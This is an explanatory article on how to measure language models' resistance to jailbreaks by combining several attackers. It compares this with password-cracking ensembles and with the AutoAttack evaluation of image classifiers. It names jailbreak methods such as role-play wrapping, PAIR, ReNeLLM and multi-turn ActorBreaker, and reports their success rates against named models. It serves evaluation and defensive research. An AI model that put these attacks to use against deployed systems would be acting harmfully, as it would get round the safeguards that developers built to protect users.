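# Measuring jailbreak resistance with several attackers instead of one

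## Attackers, success rates and what a resistance figure means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers may wrap the harmful request in a story or role-play, put it into code or a rare language, or use a program that tries variations until one works. Jailbreak resistance is how well a model withstands such attacks. Developers and outside testers mostly measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack worked, so a model with a rate of 3% looks safer than one with a rate of 40%.

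Whether a model with a lower attack success rate is safer depends on which attack produced each rate. Testers have seen a single model's rate rise from 1% to almost 80% when they replaced one published attack with another.

### The parts of a jailbreak test

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker turns a harmful prompt P that the model would refuse into a new prompt T(P) and sends that instead. A judge, which may be a rule, another model or a person, then checks the reply against the original P and returns true or false. The judge uses P because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

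A full test needs a set of requests, a target, at least one attacker, a budget and a judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a large test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, began with 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Its targets were eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A target can also be a model together with the filters around it, and then the result describes the whole system. The benchmark reported results for eleven attackers. An attacker is one attack method with its settings and budget, whether a program, a person or a team carries it out. The budget allowed one prompt and one reply. A group of language models served as judge, and the team checked its verdicts against human labels. The targets gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time on the plain requests and 18.65% of the time under attack.

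An attacker's budget can be measured in several ways, such as attempts, computation, money or hours. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count calls to the target, because every attacker without inside access has to make them and anyone can count them. They gave two programs five calls per request against Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The program that searches a branching tree of rewritten prompts succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests, and the one that sends random variations of the request succeeded on 43.5%. At 100 calls, the random variations did better, with 96.0% against 91.5% for the tree search. Counting calls leaves out other resources, and attackers vary enormously in how much of those they use. On a similar small model, Xu and colleagues tested thirteen attackers and measured an average of under 900 tokens (fragments of words) for the one that used the fewest and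 about 444,000 for the one that used the most.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals an attacker reached, while the name suggests a share of attacks. Under the usual rule, a request counts as a success if any attempt within the budget produced a reply that the judge rates as harmful. So an attacker that sends 100 prompts for each of ten requests, and gets one harmful answer for each of four requests, has a rate of 40%, although 996 of its 1,000 prompts failed.

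### Two explanations for a low rate

Suppose a tester runs one attacker against a new model and gets a 2% success rate. The model may be hard to jailbreak, or the attacker may be bad at jailbreaking it, in which case a better one would have scored far higher. The tester can't tell which from the 2% figure alone.

Xu and colleagues ran their thirteen attackers against ten models dating from 2023 to 2025, none of which is current, and found that success rates against the same model could vary widely. GPTFuzzer, a program that mutates ready-made prompt templates, succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1.0% of requests. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and sets it inside another task, succeeded on 79.5%. A tester who used only GPTFuzzer would have reported that the model was nearly jailbreak-proof.

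Trying an attacker on a model known to be weak can show that the attacker works, but not that it will work on other models, because success on one target carries over poorly to another. GPTFuzzer passes this check, with a 92.5% success rate on the old GPT-3.5-Turbo. ReNeLLM reached at least 66% on eight of the ten models but 0.0% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. ActorBreaker, which works through a conversation of several turns, succeeded against the same model on 73.0% of requests, so ReNeLLM's result alone would have been a misleading measure of the model's resistance.

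In the MLCommons results, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons: real robustness, failure to understand the transformed prompts, effects of the judge or of how the model generated its text, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak regardless of what it asked for. The second reason would mean the attack was weak, since a model can't give a harmful answer to a disguised request it can't read. A judge that misses successful attacks would also lower the measured rate.

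If the judge is right, one successful attack therefore proves that the target has a weakness, while a failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find one. An attack success rate is best read as a lower bound on what the best attacker would achieve under the same limits, which could be much higher. A high rate is good evidence of a weak target, but a low rate is evidence of resistance only to the extent that the tester can show the attackers were capable.

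### Mean rate, best single rate and union coverage

The usual remedy is to run several attackers, called an ensemble, on the same requests and combine their results. There are several ways to combine them. The example below has three imaginary attackers and ten requests, with a cross for each success.

| Attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
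| A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 40% |
| B | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| C | | | | | | | × | | | | 10% |
| At least one | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 70% |

The same thirty results against the same target give three different figures. The mean rate, 30%, is the average of the attackers' success rates. The best single rate, 40%, is the highest success rate of any one attacker. Union coverage, 70%, is the share of requests on which at least one attacker succeeded.

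The mean success rate applies to an adversary who picks a method from the list at random. The best single rate applies to one who knows which method works best on average and uses only that, and union coverage applies to one willing to try every method. Trying every method also takes more attempts. If each attacker may make 20 attempts per request, the ensemble may make 60, so a fair comparison would give a single attacker 60 as well.

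The mean is an awkward safety figure because it can fall when the target has not changed. Adding a fourth attacker that fails on all ten requests, for example, lowers it to 22.5%. Union coverage stays at 70%, because an extra attacker can never lower it. The 18.65% from MLCommons is a mean over attackers and targets, so nobody can work out from it how many of the 264 requests at least one attacker succeeded on against a given model.

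To calculate union coverage, a tester needs the results for each request. The separate success rates give only a range. Coverage is at least the best single rate, because the union includes every request on which the best attacker succeeded, and at most the sum of the rates or 100%, whichever is smaller. In the example, the rates of 40%, 40% and 10% put coverage between 40% and 90%, a range too wide to be much use. The actual coverage is 70%, because A and B both succeeded on requests 3 and 4 and the sum counts those 20 points twice.

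A middle estimate comes from assuming that the attackers succeed independently, so that A's success on a request has no bearing on B's chances with it. The chance that all three fail is then the product of their failure rates, and expected coverage is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.324 = 67.6%

Real attackers' combined coverage can be lower or higher than this value. It is lower when requests differ in difficulty. For example, if two attackers each have a 90% chance of success on the easy half of the requests and a 10% chance on the hard half, each has an overall rate of 50%, and the formula gives 75% for the pair. Their combined coverage would average 99% on the easy half and 19% on the hard half, or 59% overall, because both mostly succeed on the same easy requests. Coverage is higher than the formula gives when attackers exploit different weaknesses. If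 one works only on requests about fraud and the other only on requests about weapons, their successes never overlap, and two rates of 50% could add up to 100%.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts aimed at another. They ran three versions of it, each with different instructions, on the same 100 requests to Mistral-7B. With one round of rewriting, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests. At least one version succeeded on 48%, twice the best single rate and almost exactly the 49% expected if their successes were independent. With three rounds, the versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69%, and at least one succeeded on 88%, compared with the 93% expected under independence. All three versions failed on twelve requests instead of the expected seven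 or so, which is what a small core of hard requests would produce.

The same arithmetic applies to one attacker that tries repeatedly. If each attempt has a fixed chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not fit attackers that learn as they go, or requests of unequal difficulty.

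### Access, adaptation and the threat model

An attacker's strength depends partly on how much it knows about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For language models, white-box access usually means access to the parameters and the gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would shift the output. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial model, but testers use it to see how the model holds up in conditions near the worst case.

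A low success rate can partly reflect how little access the attacker had to the model. LLM-Adaptive, one of the attackers in Xu and colleagues' comparison, relies on technical signals from the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Its success rate was between 91% and 99% on six of the ten models and between 0% and 5% on the other four. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to better safety training, which may well be right. But all four are closed models that outsiders reach only through the developer's interface, and an attacker that gets fewer signals will do worse however well the model is trained. Access can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5-Turbo is also closed and the attacker succeeded 95% of the time on it.

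A static attack is one the tester fixes in advance and does not change in response to the target, such as a list of old prompts. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for the defence under test. Programs like PAIR adapt in a limited way, because they change their prompts after each refusal but keep the same search procedure. The distinction matters most for new defences, whose builders have usually seen the static attacks and can train against them. NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and observes that new defences often look very powerful until an unforeseen type of attack appears.

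All of these choices belong in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Chouldechova and colleagues define it more formally with three components: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test requests are sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A success rate then estimates the chance of success on a goal from that distribution under those conditions. If the conditions change, it estimates a different quantity. They liken comparing success rates measured under different conditions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

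A reassuring result applies only within its threat model. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues assume a black-box attacker with a single prompt and state that they exclude multi-turn attacks, which is reasonable for a first full release. However, a buyer can't use a low rate on that benchmark to judge resistance to an attacker like ActorBreaker, whose conversations succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max when ReNeLLM had scored zero.

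Password strength poses the same measurement problem. Researchers estimate it by counting the guesses a cracking program needs, but a high count can come from a good password or a poor program. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* by testing the same passwords against several programs and professional crackers.

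## Password cracking: four automated guessers compared with professionals

Password crackers often work on stolen databases. A careful website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is easy to compute from the password and hard to reverse. A thief who has the hashes guesses a password, hashes the guess and looks for a match. The website can't lock the thief out after a few wrong tries, so only time and hardware limit the number of guesses. Even in 2015, an attacker with good equipment could make 100 trillion guesses in hours if the site used a fast hash function.

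A password's guess number is how many guesses a given cracking method makes before reaching it. When Ur and colleagues began their study, most researchers ran a single method, often with default settings, and used the guess numbers to measure password strength. They assumed that real attackers would do about as well, but nobody had tested this against professionals.

### Four sets of passwords and a hired firm

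The main experiment used 9,106 passwords that people had made up for earlier studies, each set under a different composition rule.

| Set | Rule for creating a password | Passwords | Share the professionals cracked within 100 trillion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | At least 8 characters | 3,062 | Not attempted |
| Complex | At least 8 characters, including lowercase, uppercase, digits and symbols | 3,000 | 44% |
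| LongBasic | At least 16 characters | 2,054 | 33% |
| LongComplex | At least 12 characters, of at least three kinds | 990 | 33% |

Paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk made up the passwords, and they may have taken less care than they would with a real account. Leaked passwords would have been more realistic, but no major leak contained passwords made under strict rules, and professional crackers would already have seen any famous leak. To check whether the source of the passwords mattered, the team repeated the Basic analysis on 15,000 passwords from each of two real leaks and got about the same results. It had no comparable leak for the stricter sets.

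The professionals came from KoreLogic, a security firm that recovers passwords for large companies and has run a well-known cracking contest since 2010. Their role resembles that of human testers of language models. KoreLogic's analysts used some of the same software as the researchers, but with word lists and rules they had refined over ten years. An experienced analyst wrote rules for each set before the attack, then added more after ten trillion guesses, based on the passwords cracked so far. Because the firm was unfamiliar with long passwords, the researchers gave it half of each long set in plain text to study and tested it on the other half. The researchers left out the Basic set because automated methods could already crack most of it.

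A pilot with another 4,239 Complex passwords tested what gave the professionals their advantage. KoreLogic attacked them once with the researchers' word list, once with publicly available rules, once with its own lists and rules, and once with those lists and rules plus any new rules it wrote during the attack. Its private rules helped far more than its private word list. The rules written during the attack also had a large effect as soon as the analyst added them.

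### How each method orders its guesses

All four automated methods started from the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words, but they differed in how they turned them into guesses and in the order of those guesses.

John the Ripper and Hashcat, two popular cracking programs, take a word list and apply "mangling rules", which change words the way people commonly do when they make passwords. Suppose the list is "monkey" and "dragon", and the rules are to add a 1 and to capitalize the first letter. John the Ripper applies each rule to the whole list before trying the next rule, so it guesses monkey1, dragon1, Monkey, Dragon. Hashcat applies every rule to each word before trying the next word, so it guesses monkey1, Monkey, dragon1, Dragon.

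The difference is trivial with two words, but the Hashcat setup in the study had about 1.4 million rules, so the program made roughly that many guesses from the first word before it tried the second. It reached the ten-thousandth word only after about 14 billion guesses. This helps explain why Hashcat did badly early on and kept improving after others had slowed down.

The third method, a probabilistic context-free grammar, learns templates from known passwords. It treats "monkey99" as six letters followed by two digits. The probability of a password is the probability of its template multiplied by the probability of each piece. If 2% of passwords had this template, "monkey" made up 0.1% of the six-letter pieces and "99" made up 3% of the two-digit pieces, the result would be

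0.02 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.0000006,

or six in ten million. The method makes its guesses from the most probable to the least. It can guess "monkey73" without ever having seen it, because it combines pieces from different passwords.

The Markov model estimates how likely each character is given the five before it, multiplies these probabilities, and again guesses the most likely passwords first. This suits long passwords with predictable runs of characters. Its first thirty guesses for the LongBasic set included "password123456789" and "qwertyuiopasdfgh", neither of which John the Ripper guessed.

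The methods also needed very different amounts of time and hardware. The Markov model took three days on a server worth about $10,000 to produce ten billion guesses. In the same time, Hashcat made a quadrillion, 100,000 times as many, on a single graphics card worth about $500. On the Complex set, the Markov model stopped after about 50 million valid guesses, while the grammar made a trillion. The researchers therefore compared methods directly only at equal numbers of guesses.

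### Default settings made passwords look stronger

With a small rule set that many people use as the default, Hashcat cracked about 2% of the Complex passwords before it ran out of guesses. With a much larger rule set from a professional password auditor, it cracked 30%. John the Ripper cracked under 3% with its default rules and 29% after the team added 5,146 rules from KoreLogic's 2010 contest. The default rules had produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that met the requirements for a Complex password.

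With its default settings, John the Ripper cracked no more than 3% of these passwords, so a researcher who used those settings would have concluded that at least 97% could resist it. With tuned settings, it could crack about ten times as many as that test found. The two tuned programs' results differed by only about one percentage point, so settings mattered far more here than the choice of program. A tester who reproduces a jailbreak attack poorly can likewise overestimate a model's resistance to it.

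### Similar totals, different passwords

Two methods can crack the same share of a set without cracking the same passwords. Ur and colleagues compared John the Ripper, Hashcat and the grammar, leaving out the Markov model because it had stopped early. Of the Basic passwords that at least one of the three methods cracked, about three quarters were cracked by all three and 11% by only one. In the other three sets, 28% of the cracked passwords were cracked by only one method. The overlap was smallest for LongBasic, where 6% were cracked by all three.

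Guess numbers varied even more. Among passwords cracked by John the Ripper, the grammar or both, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten. John the Ripper reached "P@ssw0rd!" in 801 guesses, while the grammar did not find it in a trillion. The grammar did better on others, including "Abc@1993", which it found in 48,670 guesses and John the Ripper never found. The Markov model's guess numbers differed by at least a factor of ten from the grammar's for 41% of passwords, and from John the Ripper's for 37%. When only one method found a password, the researchers counted the other as finding it on its next guess, so the true gaps are at least this large.

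The grammar missed "P@ssw0rd!" because it cuts a password wherever the kind of character changes. It splits this one into "P", "@", "ssw", "0", "rd" and "!", then multiplies the low probability of that unusual template by the low probabilities of unusual pieces such as "ssw". Nothing in the grammar links the pieces to the word "password". John the Ripper can start from the whole word and apply rules that replace letters with similar-looking symbols. Someone who tested passwords only with the grammar could easily conclude that such substitutions make them much stronger.

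The choice of method could reverse the answer to whether a second kind of character makes a Basic password harder to crack. The Markov model cracked 63% of passwords with one kind of character and 52% of those with two, which suggests that the second kind helps. John the Ripper's success rate barely changed, at 72% and 70%. The grammar cracked 78% of passwords with one kind and 86% of those with two, so by that measure the second kind made passwords easier to crack.

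### The minimum guess number and the professionals

Ur and colleagues combined the four methods by taking the smallest guess number any of them produced for each password. They called this minimum guess number Min_auto. It works like union coverage, because the share of passwords with a Min_auto of a billion or less is the share that at least one method cracks within a billion guesses.

The combination did much better than either cracking program on the Complex set. John the Ripper needed almost a trillion guesses to crack 30% of the set, and Hashcat needed more than ten trillion. The combination, measured by the minimum guess number, needed just under 100 billion. At ten trillion guesses, it had cracked over 40%.

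The professionals eventually cracked more passwords than any single automated method, but they started slowly. On LongComplex, all four automated methods stayed ahead until past ten trillion guesses, even though the professionals had studied half of the set beforehand. Up to about that point, the professionals never did much better than the minimum guess number would predict, and they often did worse. The researchers concluded that several well-tuned methods together, but not one alone, could stand in for an expert attacker.

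This conclusion is weaker for longer attacks. After ten trillion guesses, the analyst wrote rules that sharply increased the number of passwords cracked in all three sets. On LongComplex, the professionals had cracked very few passwords by then, but they cracked about a third of the set between 10 and 100 trillion guesses. Hashcat, the only automated method to go past ten trillion guesses on every set, kept finding passwords but showed no comparable jump. Most of the ensemble had run out of guesses by the time the professionals adapted most effectively, so the study can't show how well it would have kept up. The comparison also included only one professional firm.

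### What it costs to run four methods

The minimum guess number leaves out the guesses wasted on the other three methods. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which method will work has to make those guesses too.

An attacker who takes one guess from each of the four methods in turn will have made 4g guesses by the time each method has made g. A password with a minimum guess number of g therefore takes at most 4g guesses, or fewer if the attacker skips repeated guesses.

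For "P@ssw0rd!", the limit is 4 × 801 = 3,204 guesses, compared with more than a trillion for an attacker who relied on the grammar alone. A factor of four is also smaller than the tenfold gap between John the Ripper and the grammar on 51% of passwords. Multiplying the combined attack's 100 billion guesses on the Complex set by four gives 400 billion, still less than half of what John the Ripper needed to crack 30%.

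The same argument applies to time. If one method would crack a password in an hour, an attacker who divides the same computer's time equally between four methods will need at most four hours. When the hash is fast, splitting time makes more sense than splitting guesses, because with equal guesses Hashcat would have to wait for the much slower Markov model. When the hash is deliberately slow, checking each guess takes most of the time, so the two ways of splitting give nearly the same result.

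The extra guesses do matter when results are close. At ten trillion guesses per method, the ensemble may have used forty trillion, so comparing it with professionals who have made ten trillion favors the ensemble. An attacker who already knows the best method for a particular password also gains nothing from the other three. An attacker who doesn't know may need up to four times as many guesses, and that factor grows with each method added.

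### Ranking sets and rating single passwords

One method was enough for some purposes, and a company choosing between these composition rules would probably have made the same choice with any well-tuned method. Basic passwords were easy for every automated method to guess, and LongBasic passwords were relatively vulnerable early on. After trillions of guesses, LongComplex passwords held up better than Complex ones against John the Ripper, Hashcat and the grammar. The professionals' results led to similar conclusions, except that LongComplex passwords resisted the professionals' first trillion guesses better than the minimum guess number suggested.

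The methods agreed on order, but the size of their estimates still depended heavily on the method. After ten billion guesses, the grammar had cracked 20% of the Complex passwords, while John the Ripper and Hashcat had each cracked under 3%. Ratings of single passwords were even less reliable, as with "P@ssw0rd!". This is a serious problem for a strength meter, the bar on a sign-up page that rates a new password, because it judges one password at a time. Ur and colleagues recommended using the minimum guess number for both sets of passwords and single passwords, but the case for it is much stronger for single passwords.

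### Better guessers since 2015

Combining the four guessers might have helped only because each one was mediocre. A year later, members of the same research group tested a much stronger guesser. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict each character of a password from up to ten characters before it. They tested it on essentially the same four password sets and on 30,000 passwords leaked from the web host 000webhost.

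Listing ten billion guesses from the network would have taken about 16 days, so the researchers estimated most guess numbers by sampling. They drew at least a million random passwords from the model and used them to estimate how many possible passwords were more probable than a given password. This let them simulate attacks that would take far too long to run.

Within a quadrillion guesses, the network cracked 70% of the Complex passwords, compared with 57% for the next best method. From about ten billion guesses onward, it beat every other single method on every set, except when the researchers trained it on a larger collection of leaks that suited the 000webhost passwords badly. But combining all the methods, by taking the lowest guess count any of them needed for each password, beat the network alone. The network was particularly good at guessing passwords unlike those in its training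 data, but slow to guess some that resembled dictionary words or appeared rarely in the data, which other methods guessed easily. In *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2017), a summary for a wider audience, the researchers recommended the network to anyone who could use only one method, but still rated the combination higher.

They also used the ensemble to check a faster single method. A web page can't run five cracking methods while a user types, so they compressed the network to fit on the page and compared its ratings with the minimum guess number from all the full-size methods. To be cautious, they divided the small network's guess numbers by 300. It still made the dangerous error of rating 164 of the 3,062 Basic passwords as harder to guess than they were, compared with 270 for zxcvbn, a popular strength meter.

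The 2016 network remains competitive with newer guessers. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) compared six neural guessers on eight leaked password sets, with up to 500 million guesses each. Its version of the 2016 network cracked the most passwords, 49% on average. PassGPT, which uses the design of the early language model GPT-2, cracked 37%, and the other four cracked between 9% and 15%.

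Combining the six gave clear gains over the 2016 network alone on passwords from LinkedIn and RockYou, but only about one percentage point on those from 000webhost and the Russian service Mail.ru. Even that small gain may overstate the ensemble's advantage, because the ensemble had six times the budget of the 2016 network alone. But the ensemble contained only neural guessers trained on the same data, and Corrias and colleagues tested Hashcat and a grammar separately. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about what a more varied ensemble would achieve.

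The strongest evidence for relying on one guesser comes from *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023), whose model uses auxiliary data to adapt to the passwords it is attacking. Averaged over 100 leaks, the model's early guesses beat the minimum guess number of all the other models tested, and it was about level with that minimum after 100 million guesses. The minimum favors the other models because it leaves out the work of running several of them. For estimating what share of a large set an attacker could crack, a guesser this good may well replace an older ensemble.

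That result does not extend to individual passwords, because equal averages don't show how many of them the new model would overrate. The researchers also compared the new model with the ensemble but did not test adding it. Adding it could lower the minimum guess numbers but not raise them, and would use one more share of the budget. The researchers could tell that their guesser was good enough to use alone only because they had run the others.

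### Choosing guessers that add something

The strongest guessers are not always the best choice for a tester who can run only two or three. *Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (2020) measured how similar the sets of passwords cracked by different guessers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Sem, a strong guesser, scored 0.902 against a version of the grammar, while the weaker John the Ripper scored 0.675. Someone who already runs the grammar may gain more by adding John the Ripper than Sem, because Sem mostly cracks passwords that the grammar has already cracked.

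The results from Corrias and colleagues seem to contradict this. PassGPT's guesses were more like those of the 2016 network than any other guesser's were, yet adding it helped more on average than adding the other four together. But the two studies compared different things. Corrias and colleagues measured similarity over all the guesses, most of which were wrong, and two guessers can easily differ in their wrong guesses. The four weaker guessers made very different guesses from the 2016 network, but most of the passwords they cracked were ones it had cracked too. PassGPT, by contrast, did slightly better than the network on passwords of 11 or 12 characters. A guesser's usefulness depends on how many new successes it adds, which a tester can measure directly by running it on a sample.

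### Guessers that adapt during the attack

KoreLogic's late gains came from rules that an analyst wrote after seeing which passwords had already been cracked. *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength* (Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues, 2020) automated two parts of this skill. First, a neural network estimates which mangling rules suit each word, since people might add a year to a name but rarely to a string of digits. At a typical setting, it kept only 10% to 15% of the rules for each word and still found almost as many passwords, so about 90% of the guesses in an ordinary attack were wasted.

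Second, the program adds every password it cracks to its word list and applies the rules to it again. In an attack on passwords from the software site phpBB, one rule happened to turn "steph" into "phpphp", which was someone's password. Many users had put the site's name into their passwords, so variations on "phpphp" led to many more cracked passwords.

Adding cracked passwords to the word list during an attack made the starting list much less important. In one test on passwords from the video service Animoto, an ordinary attack cracked about 15% with a small word list and more than 80% with a large one. With cracked passwords added, it reached about 80% from either list. The improvement was much smaller in some other tests, especially where the original list was already good.

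This addresses the problem of poor settings that Ur and colleagues had found, and it makes one attacker much more robust. We don't know whether it makes other attackers unnecessary, because Pasquini and colleagues compared the full program only with individual rivals, not with the minimum over several. The program beat a neural guesser of the 2016 type on two of three leaks and lost on the third.

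Adaptation also makes a password's guess number harder to define. With a fixed method, the number is the same whatever other passwords are in the database, but with an adaptive attacker it depends on what the attacker has already cracked. For example, a password built around the site's name may be safe until the attacker cracks another user's similar password. Rating a single password therefore requires an assumption about the other passwords in the database.

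### Strength meters and different kinds of attacker

A strength meter may also do well against one attacker and badly against another. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *No Single Silver Bullet*, scored twelve meters on passwords from fourteen leaks, seven English and seven Chinese. They considered online attackers, who get at most 10,000 guesses on a live login page, and offline attackers, who can make billions of guesses against a stolen database. They simulated offline attacks using brute force, word lists with rules, probability models and a combination of all three.

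The paper's example of disagreement between methods is the password "111222tianya", which includes the name of a Chinese forum. John the Ripper guessed it in 10 tries using the forum's leaked passwords as its word list, while a Markov model trained on the same leak took 83,120. Since both had the same data, the gap came from the methods. Only the first count is within the 10,000 tries allowed on a login page, which is the cutoff between the two kinds of attack.

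The researchers tested the meters' accuracy differently for the two situations. On a login page, only the most popular passwords are at risk, so they checked whether a meter ranked passwords by popularity, with more weight on the common ones. For a stolen database, they measured how clearly a meter's ratings separated the passwords that an attacker cracked from the rest. One of their scores counted calling a weak password strong four times as much as calling a strong password weak, because the first mistake leaves the user exposed.

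The most accurate meter for login pages was fuzzyPSM, which models how people modify and reuse old passwords. The best for stolen databases was MultiPSM, a small ensemble that combines a list of banned passwords, a check for passwords vulnerable to brute force and two Markov models. Wang and colleagues expect a realistic attacker to keep using older methods alongside the probability models that crack more passwords, because the older methods are faster, use fewer resources and are easier to set up. A tester who drops an old method when a stronger one appears may therefore be dropping one that attackers still use.

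### Bounds on an ideal guesser

Every result so far depends on which guessers people have built. An ideal guesser would know exactly how common each password is and try the most common first. Nobody has such a guesser, but *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) shows how to calculate a lower bound on how many passwords it could crack.

The researchers split a random sample of passwords into two parts. They train a cracking model on the first part and count how many passwords in the second it cracks within G guesses. The ideal guesser would on average crack at least as many, because no other list of G guesses covers more users. The only remaining doubt is whether the model, by chance, cracked more passwords in the second part than it would on average.

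Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck can raise the model's measured rate. If the second part has d passwords, the chance that the measured rate exceeds the true rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2dε²). If the model cracks 40% of 25,000 passwords and ε is one percentage point, that chance is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%. We can therefore be more than 99% confident that an ideal guesser would crack at least 39% of all passwords from the same source within G guesses.

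Any cracking model can supply such a bound, and combining approaches can raise it. The paper's hybrid attacker first tries every password in the first part of the sample, then uses its remaining guesses on the model's suggestions. Starting with the sample covers common passwords that the model alone may be slow to reach, and the model supplies further guesses once the sample runs out.

An ensemble also gives a bound, provided the tester counts all its guesses. If four methods make G guesses each, the share of passwords cracked by at least one of them is a lower bound on the share an ideal guesser would crack with 4G guesses. It may not be a lower bound for G guesses, because a single list of that length might not include every guess that succeeded.

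Like attack success rates, these bounds can prove weakness but not strength. They also apply only to sets of passwords, because the calculation averages over a sample. For a single password, a tester has only the smallest guess number any method has produced so far, and another method may need fewer guesses.

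## Image classifiers: the AutoAttack ensemble and its limits

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it choose the wrong category by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They limit the size of the change, most often by letting each color value shift by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

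The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the cap. Nobody can compute this exactly for large classifiers, so testers run an attack and count the images that are still labeled correctly. A weak attack misses images that a stronger one would get misclassified, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real figure. For the same reason, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound.

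### Why weak defences looked strong

Most attacks on classifiers are white-box and use gradients. The most popular, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how to nudge each pixel to increase the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It takes a step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats.

Many researchers who proposed defences before 2020 tested them only with PGD or a weaker attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified PGD's fixed step size as one of two common reasons why it fails. A step size that suits one classifier may not suit another, and running PGD for longer doesn't solve this because the loss soon stops rising.

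The other problem is the standard loss function, cross-entropy, which goes flat when a classifier is extremely confident. If the probability of the correct class is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this without changing any of the classifier's decisions, for example by multiplying all the class scores by 1,000. The highest score stays highest, but its probability moves closer to 1. In one defence from 2019, almost every gradient value was zero. Croce and Hein got a much more accurate result from the same attack by dividing the scores by a constant.

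Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already developed ways around misleading gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and used them to get past seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference.

Some tests also contained plain mistakes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed that one paper's PGD attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with another loss, though results with different losses usually differ by a few points at most. They found that that paper's code omitted a standard step of PGD.

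### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attackers, which image researchers simply call attacks.

The first attack is a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore and checks its progress at set points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

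The second attack moves in the same way but uses a new loss that rescaling can't flatten. In its basic form, for an image the classifier still gets right, the loss is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 10, 8 and 5, this gives −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −2,000/5,000, which is still −0.4. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong categories in turn.

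The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, while the two PGD versions accept any error within the cap. FAB also needs gradients, but it still works on some classifiers whose gradients mislead PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by distorting them. It tries random changes, checks the classifier's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

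AutoAttack uses the same settings for every classifier. Guidelines for testing defences already existed, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could get poor results, and blamed the need to retune attacks for each defence. As with the password-cracking programs, poor tuning made the defences look stronger. Fixed settings prevent testers from choosing bad ones, whether through carelessness or because they want the defence to succeed.

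An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Union coverage applies the same rule to requests.

### Results on more than 50 classifiers

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 of them and over 30 for eight. In the worst case, robust accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero. The one exception had originally been tested with an attack that needed far more computation, and AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher. In nine further tests on classifiers with random components, AutoAttack's figure was lower every time, and by more than 10 points in seven.

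The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four of the defences on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. The first row is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images and was one of the few approaches nobody had broken.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
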